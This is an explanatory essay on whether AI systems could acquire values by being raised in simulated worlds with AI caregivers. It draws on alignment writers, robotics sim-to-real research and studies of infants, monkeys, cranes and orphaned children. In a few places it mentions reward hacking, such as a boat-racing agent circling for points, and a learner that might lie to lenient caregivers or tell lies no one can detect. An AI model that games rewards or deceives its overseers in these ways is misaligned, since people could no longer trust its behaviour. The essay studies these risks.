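# Simulated worlds and AI caregivers as a source of values for AI

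## What a simulated upbringing is meant to supply

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems goals and values that people would endorse. Developers mostly pursue it by writing down how a system should behave and by scoring its answers during training. A smaller group of researchers has proposed an approach modeled on child-rearing. Developers would build a simulated world, a piece of software with its own places, objects and inhabitants, and a young AI, called the learner, would grow up there with simulated caregivers. These caregivers are programs, today often language models, that play the part of parents and teachers. If all went well, the learner would leave that world with something like the concern for other people that most children acquire at home.

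The idea draws on human parenting. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that parents have always faced an alignment problem. They have to raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also revise or reject them. She sees two problems with a machine that simply finds out what people want and does it. First, people are poor judges of their own goals. Gopnik, for example, wanted to write her column but managed it only by switching off the internet. Second, an intelligent agent in a changing world has to set new goals for itself, which it cannot do if it only obeys. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected place to experiment and develop values that suit new circumstances. The carer also expands her own interests to include the child's, which makes this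 kind of care different from a bargain between equals.

Human families show that an upbringing can instill values, but that doesn't give us a method for doing it. Gopnik writes that caregivers "somehow" accomplish this, leaving open which parts of the job a program could take over.

Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, sees AI training as moving independently towards a caregiving relationship. Engineers began by writing reward functions, formulas that award a system points for its actions. Later they had systems infer a person's aims from demonstrations, and then from people's choices between two samples of the system's behaviour. Explicit rewards backfire in families much as they do in software. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found her forcing him to drink water so that she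 would earn more. An AI playing a boat-racing game for points left the course and circled endlessly in a harbour, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing. Christian notes that parents use such incentives as a short-term tactic within broader aims. A simulated mother who only handed out points would reproduce the tactic without those aims.

### Drives before experience

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does, has summarized the proposal as appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience yielding an AI with prosocial goals and values. Social instincts are one kind of innate drive, a reward signal that a learner has before it has any experience, such as a human infant's pleasure in a friendly face.

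Life experience alone cannot give an AI human values. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human homes, with affection and firm boundaries, and Byrnes remarks that the stories often end with someone losing a limb. He also imagines AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself chess, in a body that wanders around a house until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years. Although it learns the whole time and is surrounded by loving people, it ends up with good intuitions about chess positions, not human values. A model that learns only to predict what people say next does not have a human childhood either. It will produce "I'm hungry" where people tend to say it, and will learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal doesn't help it predict.

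Children, by contrast, seem to be born with a good deal that an upbringing can build on. Christian describes work by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-olds saw an adult with full hands trying to open a door and went to help unasked. Children do this years before they pass the standard test of understanding what someone else believes, and their helping appears to go beyond that of our nearest primate relatives. This inclination to help may be part of what a chimpanzee raised in a nursery lacks.

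In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the underlying mistake the Detached Lever Fallacy. The name comes from a science-fiction scene in which a crew captures an alien ship that can dematerialize, removes the lever that triggers this, and takes it home. Their own ship can then dematerialize too, as if the lever had contained the machinery. Kind and occasionally strict parenting is like that lever. It works on a human child because it triggers machinery that evolution built. People overlook this machinery because it is much the same in every child, while parenting varies from home to home.

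Yudkowsky uses the example of an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but this animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also needs a sensor for cold and a connection from the sensor to the fur. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly is harder to design than one that is kind regardless. Children also do not simply copy what they hear and see. Those who grow up among speakers of a makeshift mixture of languages develop a full grammatical language that the adults around them did not use.

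The economist Robin Hanson asked in reply whether a grown AI's character wouldn't still depend on its upbringing. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the programmers would have determined how. Another reader disputed the premise about complexity, arguing that for a general learner, a broad ability can be simpler than a narrow one. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. An AI clever enough to learn anything might then learn kindness without special machinery for it. This is a fair point about knowledge, since a capable learner will find out what kindness is and when people expect it. But it may still not want to be kind, and the drives are meant to supply that motivation.

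Language models make the contrast between drives and experience less clear than it was in 2008. They would begin a simulated childhood having already absorbed a great deal of human behaviour from text, so they resemble neither a rock nor a chess program. The text and any later training take the place of instincts in the formula, and the result would depend heavily on how well they do so.

In a 2017 paper on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, David Jilk and colleagues proposed raising such an AI in a loving human family, but only after engineers had worked out how human social instincts operate and installed them. They also suggested that drives towards social contact may be essential for intelligence to develop. Byrnes agrees that the drives must come first. He thinks a loving family would then probably be enough, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical, and he suspects that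 long exposure to the real world would undo much of what any childhood had taught. One of Jilk's co-authors has since lost faith in the approach, arguing that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and that people who have them still behave badly outside the society that restrains them.

Byrnes names two drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself, and he traces pride, honesty and respect for norms to it. He wants both because a powerful AI with sympathy alone might decide to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He would leave out the human enjoyment of an enemy's pain and the urge to pick fights. He warns that the same drives may not yield the same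 behaviour in a being without a human body, culture or pace of life.

### The cost of human company

The learner's pace of life is also a practical problem for anyone who wants real people as parents. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers are ten thousand times worse than nature at running the brain's work in parallel, as Byrnes supposes, the learner would live 1,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, twenty years of childhood and adolescence would take about 7.3 days.

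Conversations with real people can't be sped up along with the simulation, which runs through twenty years in 7.3 days. If the learner needs 5,000 hours of conversation, or about 41 minutes per simulated day, that takes 208 days, even with people working in shifts around the clock. Ten copies of the learner could each spend 500 hours with a different person and pool what they learned, which would cut the time to about 21 days. That is still nearly three times as long as the simulation takes, and Byrnes suspects that the learner might learn a little less from pooled hours than from the same hours in sequence. Developers would probably also have to raise many learners before they got one right. In a year of continuous running, they could complete about fifty childhoods of 7.3 days each, but only one if each childhood required 208 days of conversation.

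A simulated caregiver that ran at the learner's speed would get through the 5,000 hours in five hours. That speed makes simulation attractive, but it also creates competitive pressure, because teams that insisted on live parents would fall behind teams that had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they could do without them. Recordings of people could also avoid the delay, since a learner can watch them at any speed. Another advantage of simulation is that it puts no real family at risk and lets developers run the same childhood twice with one thing changed.

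The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and Byrnes says the true figure could be much lower or higher. At about 35 times human speed, the twenty-year upbringing would take 208 days, and the case for replacing the parents would be much weaker.

### Three signals from a real upbringing

Five hours of simulated parenting are worthwhile only if they teach what 208 days of real company would. The simulation may lose the contingent emotional response, real consequences and shared vulnerability of a real upbringing.

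A parent's delight or dismay depends on what the child has just done, and the degree of this dependence is called contingency. A learner with something like Approval Reward could use contingent responses to learn how its conduct affects others, but it could not learn this from smiles given on a fixed schedule.

When a child breaks a toy or hurts a friend, the damage remains after the adult has stopped talking about it, and nobody can undo it. Such consequences might teach a learner to be honest or gentle because of how its actions affect people, whereas scolding alone teaches it to behave well because a supervisor might notice.

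Parent and child can also both get hurt, and each relies on the other not to hurt them. A learner with nothing to lose might learn to describe harm accurately without caring about it. The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar complaint, that "computers don't give a damn".

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, builds on Haugeland's remark and holds that values grow out of care, through the practices by which things start to matter to people. If so, a developer cannot collect finished values from parents and copy them into a learner. Rousse adds that care in this sense is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as doctors at Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. So giving a learner something to lose would not be enough to make it good.

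*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether the signals must be real or a convincing imitation is enough. The pessimist argues that decent behavior depends on the chance of getting caught, and a far more capable AI could find lies that no one could detect. People, too, start to behave badly when they live in isolation or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that people also behave well for audiences that will never catch them, because they care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Byrnes himself thinks some virtuous motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under particular conditions.

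If the imagined approval of a cartoon character can hold a person to a standard, a simulated parent's approval might do the same for a learner. But imagined approval may work on people only because they received real approval first and still receive it now and then. In that case, a childhood among programs would lack the real approval that the effect depends on.

### From robot simulators to simulated people

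Roboticists have had a simpler version of this problem for years. They train robots in simulators because real robots are slow, costly and breakable, and then find that the trained behaviour fails on the real machine. The sim-to-real gap is this loss or change in behaviour when something trained in simulation has to act in the real world or with real people.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that the phrase tends to blur. The reality gap lies between the environments: it measures how far the simulator's motions and sensor readings depart from the real ones. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions. If π is the policy and J the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the performance gap is

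|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

No simulator eliminates the reality gap between simulation and the real world, and none has to, because a policy that tolerates the differences can perform as well in the real world as in simulation. The simulator needs fidelity, which means a close match to the real world in the respects that affect what the robot learns.

When a simulation matches reality poorly, a policy may succeed by exploiting the error. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), for example, describes an earlier training setup that gave the pads of a simulated gripper a friction coefficient of 100. With friction that high, any squeeze holds the object frozen between the pads, even in physically implausible grips. Lower friction removed these false grips, but in the team's first experiments, policies trained from scratch at low friction learned nothing. The team tried values from 0.5 upwards and settled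 on 2. A caregiver program might need similar tuning, because accepting every attempt would allow false success, while setting standards no beginner can meet may teach nothing.

The usual remedy is domain randomization. An engineer lists the quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, mass and lighting, and gives each a range. The program draws new values from these ranges each time the simulated robot begins an attempt. A single policy must work under all the draws, so it cannot come to depend on any exact value. If the ranges are wide enough, they include the friction, mass and lighting of the real world, so running the policy there is like giving it one more draw. The ranges are typically specific. *GOTT* (2026), a study of robot hands, varies object mass from half to three times the nominal figure, object friction from 0.5 to 1.5, and motor stiffness from half to double,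 and adds random pushes of up to 2 newtons.

Varying the lighting during training can make a large difference. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid's walking policy trained with fixed lighting and camera conditions succeeded 41% of the time when both were altered. Varying the camera in training raised that to 48%, varying the lighting to 87%, and varying both to 90%. These trials took place in a simulator, so they measure tolerance of visual change but not performance on a real floor.

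Such tests date back to at least 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine used domain randomization for navigation in the real world, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026). By 2026 the tasks had become much more athletic. In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-kilogram humanoid in simulation to swing hand over hand along overhead bars. The real robot then did so while carrying a payload, while being shoved, and with the bars at different spacings. The team gave the policy key postures to guide early practice, and no version without them learned to complete the crossing, even in simulation. To help the policy further, they trained a model to estimate, from the robot's own joint and motion readings, how far its body had moved and which hook was touching a bar.

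Domain randomization varies only the properties that an engineer lists. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an automatic variant that widens or narrows each property's range according to how the policy performs at the edges of that range, but it doesn't adjust properties the engineer left out. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid trained with varied link masses and other physical properties had overly stiff ankles when it was first tested on real hardware. The team then added small random bumps in the ground to the list.

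Friction can be described by a number with a plausible range, but nobody has a short list of parameters that covers human reactions. A father's reaction to a lie depends on what the lie was about, who else heard it, what happened last week and how he thinks children ought to learn, and these factors interact. Aljalbout and colleagues count human behaviour among the sources of the reality gap, because people act in complex, context-dependent and often irrational ways. Simulators usually replace people with simple agents that have preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy can exploit whatever those agents get wrong. A language model playing the caregiver reacts far more richly, but a developer who asks it for a strict, tired or cheerful parent may still not know whether real parents fall within the range of characters it produces.

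Something missing from a simulated upbringing is also harder to discover. Developers can see a robot's stiff ankles on the first day, but a learner that had drawn the wrong lessons from simulated caregivers might keep pleasing real people for a long time, leaving its developers with no comparable fault to trace back to the simulation.

Randomization might work against contingency. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) explains, for a pole balanced on a cart, that randomization is meant to make a policy less sensitive to the parameters that vary. That is useful when the parameter is friction, but a parent wants a child to be sensitive to how other people respond. If simulated caregivers responded to the same lie with anger in one childhood and amusement in the next, a learner could reasonably conclude that responses to lying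 have nothing to teach it, or it could learn to assess each new caregiver and lie to the ones who laugh.

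## Infants and animals raised with artificial or interrupted caregivers

Since the 1950s, psychologists and biologists have removed or replaced some of what a caregiver provides to see how the young fared. Some kept a mother's face in view but stopped her from responding to her baby. Others replaced her with a cloth dummy, a video recording or a person dressed as a crane. The results suggest what an AI caregiver would have to provide, at least for the outcomes these studies measured.

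Many of these experiments are about contingency, which has a simple measure. An observer counts how often the caregiver responds just after the child does something, and how often she does the same thing when the child has done nothing. Contingency is the difference:

contingency = P(response | child acts) − P(response | child does not act).

Suppose a mother smiles within two seconds of 60% of her baby's coos, and in 10% of comparable moments without a coo. The contingency of her smiles is the difference between these rates, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If someone films her and plays the film to the baby the next day, the baby sees just as many smiles, but they are no more likely after a coo than at any other time, so the contingency is about zero. It is also zero if a mother smiles all the time (1 − 1) or never smiles (0 − 0).

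A bad response can get a high score. A father who shouts after 60% of coos and 10% of silences scores 0.5 too. The score also depends on which response the observer counts. Simulated caregivers that react to a lie sometimes with anger and sometimes with amusement would score high if the observer counts any reaction, but lower if only anger counts.

### Still faces and replayed mothers

Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face experiment in 1978. A mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at the baby with a neutral expression, without speaking or touching, and after a short time starts playing again. Researchers have since used the procedure in more than 80 studies, and meta-analyses confirmed that infants smile less, look at the mother less and show more distress while her face is still. Some of the distress continues after she resumes playing.

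The reaction appears within days of birth. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 newborns, none more than four days old, and retested them about a day later. Both times the babies looked away and cried more during the still face.

The effect also appears in very different societies, but its form varies. In *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, smiling fell among infants in the UK, urban Uganda and rural Uganda, but distress did not rise in the rural Ugandan group. *Universality without uniformity* compared three-month-olds in Münster, Germany, with Kichwa infants in rural Ecuador, using an experimenter as the partner, and found a larger drop in looking among the Kichwa infants. Many individual babies also don't react as expected. In *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior,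 dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, 68% of infants showed the effect in their positive expressions and 53% in their negative ones.

A still face removes contingency, but it also removes the mother's expressions and voice, and its strangeness alone might upset a baby. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen removed only the contingency. Mothers and babies of about two months played together over live closed-circuit television. The experimenters then showed each baby a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. She was as lively and affectionate as before, but her responses no longer fitted what the baby was doing. The babies looked away and became puzzled or distressed.

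The study was very small, and later attempts to repeat it had conflicting results. In 1998 Philippe Rochat and colleagues found no sign that two-month-olds could tell the replay from the live mother. A baby might also turn away from a replay because it comes later in the session, when the baby is getting tired. Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues controlled for this in 1999 by switching from live to replay and back to live without a break. Their two-month-olds lost interest during the replay and regained it when the live mother returned, which tiredness cannot explain. The evidence is stronger for slightly older babies. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, conclude that by four months infants respond to a replay much as they do to a still face, and that some studies find this earlier.

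Infants may care whether something responds to them even when it isn't a person. Eight-month-olds will look where an animated object on a screen turns if it has been reacting to their gaze, even though it has no face or other human features. This suggests that responsiveness can lead babies to pay attention to a simulated caregiver, but it doesn't show that they would become fond of one.

### Mismatch and repair

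Real mothers don't match their babies' every move, though a developer might conclude from the replay experiments that a simulated caregiver should. When Tronick and his colleagues coded ordinary play second by second, they found that mother and baby were in matching emotional states only about 30% of the time. The baby might look away while the mother was trying to start a game, or the mother might tickle a baby who had had enough. One of them then usually adjusted, and within a few seconds they matched again. Tronick called this repair, and he argued that it teaches infants that a bad moment can be put right and that they can help.

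Beier and Carey (2013) describe the psychologist John Watson's proposal that, from about four months, infants prefer things that respond to their actions usually but not always, and that this preference steers them towards people. A baby sees its own legs move every time it kicks, whereas a parent is sometimes busy or misunderstands.

Adding random errors to a perfectly responsive program would not reproduce the way a caregiver repairs her mistakes. Two caregivers can both have a contingency of 0.5, one because she ignores some of the baby's signals at random and the other because she gets some wrong and then tries something else. Only the second gives the baby any experience of repair. Both partners also have to be able to adjust. In the studies that Terrace and colleagues review, four-month-olds and their mothers respond to each other's changes of expression, but the mothers do more of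 the adjusting. At one month, how contingently a mother responds to her baby's sounds predicts how contingently the baby will respond to hers a month later, but the baby's contingency does not predict the mother's.

These are correlations, and responsive mothers may differ from other mothers in many ways, including the genes they pass on. It is plausible that babies learn something from repair itself, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they notice when responses stop.

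### Learning from people on screens

A baby can dislike a replayed mother and still learn from her, so other researchers have tested learning directly. Terrace and colleagues describe an experiment with nine-month-olds whose mothers answered their babbling with either a full vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. The babies began producing more sounds of the kind their mothers used. Other babies heard recordings of their mothers' responses that were not timed to their own babbling, and their babbling did not change. In this task, where the baby had to act in order to learn, learning depended on the timing of the mother's responses.

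The best-known experiment compared live speakers with videos. Babies can at first tell apart the sounds of all languages, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for foreign languages. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, gave American nine-month-olds twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. On a test of distinguishing two similar Mandarin consonants, where guessing would give 50%, the Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the control group 56.7%. After about five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

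Another 32 babies had the same speakers and materials on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound only. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, even though the DVDs contained about 50% more syllables than the live sessions.

Lack of contingency may not be the only reason for this result, because the DVD also lacked a physically present person and babies paid less attention to it. On a five-point scale, attention averaged 3.53 for the live Mandarin speakers, 2.79 for the video and 1.48 for the sound alone. Attention can't fully explain the result either, because the babies who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, but learned no more. The groups were also small, and only ten babies completed the live Mandarin sessions and the test. In other kinds of learning, infants have learned from recordings. *Plasticity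 after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites infants who regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home.

Video chat separates responsiveness from physical presence, because a person on a screen can still respond to a child. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, an experimenter performed an unfamiliar action and named it in sentences such as "I'm meeping this toy". Some children met her in person, some met her by video chat, and some watched a recording of her chatting with a different child. The children then saw two actions side by side and were asked which was meeping. They learned from the live experimenter and from video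 chat, but not from the recording. In Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*, the researchers attribute the difference to timely, meaningful responses, which work even through a screen.

A larger experiment did not support this. Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, assigned 176 toddlers to four conditions. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child or followed a fixed script. She looked into an opaque bucket and said she saw a "modi", while another unfamiliar object lay in plain view in a clear bin. The child was later asked four times to pick out the modi.

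| Speaker | Age 24 months | Age 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, scripted | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On live video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On recorded video, scripted | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The figures are average correct choices out of four. Guessing would give two, and an asterisk marks scores reliably above that. The older children learned from a speaker in the room even when she ignored what they did. Neither age group learned reliably from a responsive speaker on a screen. The younger children did learn from the responsive live speaker, but their scores did not differ reliably across the four conditions, so this is weak evidence that responsiveness helped.

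Troseth and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Roseberry's. The children in Roseberry's study heard each verb twelve times and first played with the woman on the screen, who used their names. They also took their test on a screen, whereas Troseth's had to apply a word learned from a flat image to an object they could hold. Troseth's toddlers therefore faced a small sim-to-real gap, and contingency did not close it. An earlier experiment with 24-month-olds suggests that showing children that what happens on the screen is connected to the room they are in might close it. A woman on live video spent five minutes talking with the parent, playing Simon Says and directing the child to a sticker under the chair. The children then used what she told them to find a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room.

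Older children may need less responsiveness. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports that a recorded reader did as well as a real one if she appeared to interact, by asking questions and pausing as if she could hear the answers. She could not respond to the children, so they must have relied on their experience of real conversations to fill in what was missing. A learner raised from the start among recordings, as in some infant simulators, would have no such experience. The chatbots children now use do respond to what they say, so they are closer to video chat.

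Studies of songbirds suggest that contingency matters partly because it keeps the learner engaged. Kuhl and colleagues describe white-crowned sparrows that reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live tutor. But young zebra finches can learn a song without a tutor when they can play it by pressing a key. In *Influence of behavioural contingency on developmental song learning in young zebra finches* (2026), some finches had a robot tutor that answered their calls and sang when they perched nearby, while others had a robot whose behaviour did not depend on theirs. The birds with the responsive robot spent more time beside it. They copied its song slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

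Suárez-Rivera and Lockman propose several other ways responses might help infants learn, including building on what the infant is already attending to and linking events in memory. Luchkina, Elmlinger and Goldstein think the mechanisms are still unclear. A developer therefore can't tell from this work whether a simulated caregiver's responses need to be contingent, or whether anything that held the learner's attention would work.

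### Cloth, wire and moving mothers

The screen experiments last minutes or weeks, and the babies in them still have a parent at home. Experiments on monkeys replaced the mother and severely harmed the animals. In the late 1950s Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers shortly after birth and gave them two artificial ones, a wire frame and a similar frame covered in soft cloth. Half of the infants got their milk from the wire mother, but they spent most of the day clinging to the cloth one. When something frightened them, they ran to the cloth mother, and after a while many were calm enough to look at or approach the frightening object.

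As the monkeys grew up, their behavior showed that Harlow had been wrong to conclude at first that a cloth mother supplied most of what an infant needed. Those raised with surrogates but no young companions would rock and clutch themselves, and they were by turns fearful and violent with other monkeys. Few could mate. Some of the females who did have babies ignored or attacked their firstborn, although many treated a second infant better. Comfort from the cloth mother had made the infants bolder, but they had not learned from it how to live with other monkeys.

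In a 1975 study, William Mason and Gershon Berkson gave some infant monkeys a stationary artificial mother and others one of the same kind that a motor moved around the cage. Habitual rocking was common among the infants with stationary mothers and absent among those with moving ones. Mason's monkeys with moving mothers were also less timid and more willing to approach others. The motor ran on a schedule regardless of what the infant did, so the benefit did not come from the mother responding to the infant. An infant that wanted to hold on to a moving mother had to watch, follow and sometimes dodge it. Movement prevented one symptom of isolation, but it could not replace social interaction with other monkeys.

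Contact with other young monkeys did much more for infants' social development than cloth mothers did. Infants raised with cloth mothers developed fairly normal play and sexual behaviour if they also played with peers every day. In 1972 Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that even monkeys that had spent their first six months alone largely recovered after living with younger, normally raised companions. The younger monkeys clung to them and then drew them into play.

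Peers respond to what a young monkey does, and they also bite back, run away or refuse to play. Rough play has consequences, because either animal can get hurt. Peers therefore provided all three signals that a simulated upbringing might lack, so it is impossible to tell which one produced the effect. The result does suggest that a simulated world containing only a parent would leave out something important.

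### Cranes raised by people in costume

Conservationists in the eastern United States have given whooping cranes something closer to a full simulated upbringing, then released them into the real world. They wanted to establish a new migratory population of this endangered species that would breed in Wisconsin. Handlers in crane costumes raised most of the chicks so that the birds would not become attached to humans. According to *A hierarchical nest survival model integrating incomplete temporally varying covariates*, most then learned their migration route to Florida by following an ultralight aircraft. From 2005, conservationists instead released some young birds in Wisconsin near older cranes, which were meant to show them the route.

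Much of this upbringing transferred. The cranes migrated, formed pairs, defended territories, built nests and laid fertile eggs. Of the 165 released or wild-fledged birds that had reached breeding age by 2019, 117 had tried to nest, according to *Natal dispersal of Whooping Cranes in the reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*.

The reintroduced whooping cranes have raised few young, however. Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025), in *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, followed all 194 chicks that hatched in the wild there between 2006 and 2023. Nearly a third died in their first week, and only 36 (18.6%) survived long enough to fly, compared with 36.4% in the surviving natural population. After the release of 311 captive-reared birds, the reintroduced population had about 75 cranes in 2024 and could not sustain itself.

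Cranes raised by costumed humans may never have learned how to look after chicks. The US Fish and Wildlife Service ended the aircraft-led migrations in 2016, partly because of this concern. But there are other explanations. Swarms of black flies drive birds off their nests at the main breeding site. Managers have reduced that problem by taking eggs from early nests, so that pairs nest again after the flies have gone, and by releasing birds in areas with fewer flies. More chicks now hatch, but most still die, so the flies can't account for the whole shortfall. The natural population also breeds much farther north, in different conditions, so its 36.4% is an imperfect benchmark.

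Thompson and colleagues tested whether the parents' own upbringing predicted chick survival and found no significant effect, but few chicks have yet fledged from crane-raised parents, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The pair's years of nesting together were a better predictor. In their model, a pair nesting together for the first time has a 13.1% chance of raising a given chick to flight, compared with 21.8% for a pair with six years together and 34.6% for a pair with twelve. Chicks also survived better if they had no sibling or hatched in warm weather.

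If practice does improve parenting, an artificially raised crane can learn most of what it missed by raising chicks itself, and the population's trouble is that adults die too soon, from predators, power lines, disease and gunshots. But the pairs that stayed alive and together for twelve years may have been better parents from the start. Either way, nobody could have seen the parenting problem at release, because the young birds looked competent and didn't have chicks of their own until years later.

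### The Bucharest orphanages

For human children, the strongest evidence comes from Romania, where many abandoned infants grew up in state institutions. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes such institutions as typically having many children per caregiver, rigid schedules, long periods when children are left alone, and very little engagement from staff. Children who leave institutions for families usually do better than those who stay, but this may be because families choose the healthier children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by choosing at random which children went to foster care.

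The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions in 2001, at an average age of 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that they drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families trained by the project and which would stay in ordinary institutional care. Another 72 children living with their own families served as a comparison. The project allowed children in the institutional group to leave later, and many did. By about age 12, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, the share of their lives that children had spent in an institution ranged from 4% to 100%. Differences between the original groups therefore probably understate the effect of staying in an institution.

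Foster care reduced the harm considerably but did not erase it. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that at 54 months, children assigned to institutions had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for those in foster care and 109 for those who had always lived with their families. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* cites the project as an example of incomplete recovery. Attachment improved more than IQ. In a 2010 report, 18% of the institutional group had a secure attachment to a caregiver at 42 months, compared with 49% of the foster care group and 65% of the comparison children. Children who moved to foster care before about age two tended to gain most in both IQ and attachment.

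Some benefits lasted into adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that those assigned to foster care were less irritable at 16. Other follow-ups covered brain activity and depression. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* followed up 89 of the original 136 participants at 18. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) examined heart and metabolic health.

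Random assignment shows that moving to a family caused these improvements, but a foster family changes almost everything at once. The children gained responsive adults, conversation, toys, privacy and one or two people who stayed. For AI developers, the result suggests that leaving out a caregiver is risky, but it gives little guidance on which aspects of caregiving to include.

### Social skills and values

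Most of these studies measure whether a child pays attention, learns words, forms an attachment or gets on with others. Someone who wants to raise a well-meaning AI wants to know instead what the learner cares about and how it will treat others when it has nothing to gain. The two kinds of outcome are related, since a child who can't recognize distress will struggle to relieve it. But a charming and fluent child can also be a bully, and a language model is already fluent without any upbringing. If contingent responses mainly help infants learn words, then a simulated caregiver would be teaching the AI something it can learn from text.

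A few studies come closer to values by testing whether imitating a baby makes the baby friendlier or more helpful. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* explains why a fair comparison is hard to make. In one design, the mother in the comparison condition said "Yes, good!" when her baby first did something, but not when the baby repeated the action. If a baby bangs a table five times, an imitator bangs five times and the other adult speaks once. The baby might then be friendlier to the imitator because she responds to more of its actions, not because she imitates them.

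*The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* relates babies' looking during the still-face experiment at six months to callous and unemotional behaviour in childhood. This behaviour includes a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings, so the study is much more relevant to AI developers. But because it only observed families, without intervening, it cannot separate the effect of a mother's conduct from the effects of temperament or the genes she shares with her child.

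The Bucharest project tested the same outcome in a randomized trial. In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions had more callous and unemotional traits than children who had never lived in one. Assignment to foster care reduced the traits in boys but not in girls. The researchers had observed the caregivers when the children were 42 months old, and the benefit to boys appeared to come from how the caregiver responded when the child was upset. The caregiver's general warmth did not explain it.

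One would expect this pattern if responding to a child's distress helps the child develop concern for others, and it suggests that affection alone would not be enough in a simulated parent. But this is weak evidence on which to base a design. The effect appeared in only one sex, and the study randomized placement in foster care but not how responsive each caregiver was. The scores came from questionnaires completed by the children's current caregivers, so they reflect how much a child seemed to care around the adults at home.

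## Jacob Cannell's proposal to raise agents in worlds they take for real

The adults who rated the Bucharest children could report only what the children did in front of them. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, wants to observe learners that do not know they are being watched. He described the plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), an essay better known as "LOVE in a simbox is all you need". A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed simulated world in which agents are born, grow up, compete and usually die without finding out that it is simulated.

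Cannell wants simboxes mainly for testing. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn more or less anything a person can, is probably far more dangerous than a nuclear weapon. Developers would choose a design, meaning the drives and learning rules a learner starts with. They would raise a population of learners with that design, score how the adults treat one another, and revise the design. Once a design had passed in richer and richer worlds, they would use it to raise a new learner in the real world. Because this learner is new, the values acquired in the simbox don't have to survive the move to reality, but the design has to produce good values again under different conditions.

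Cannell estimates that this could require only one extra training run. If finding a good design takes N runs anyway, all of them can be done in simboxes, followed by a final run outside.

### From self-interest to altruism

The learner starts out selfish. At first it can't recognize other people, let alone care about them, and it still needs a reason to explore. Cannell gives it a drive for empowerment, which means control over its own future. The standard definition is

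E(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here s is the learner's situation, A is what it does next, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and the maximum is over all the ways it could choose its actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that A provides about S′.

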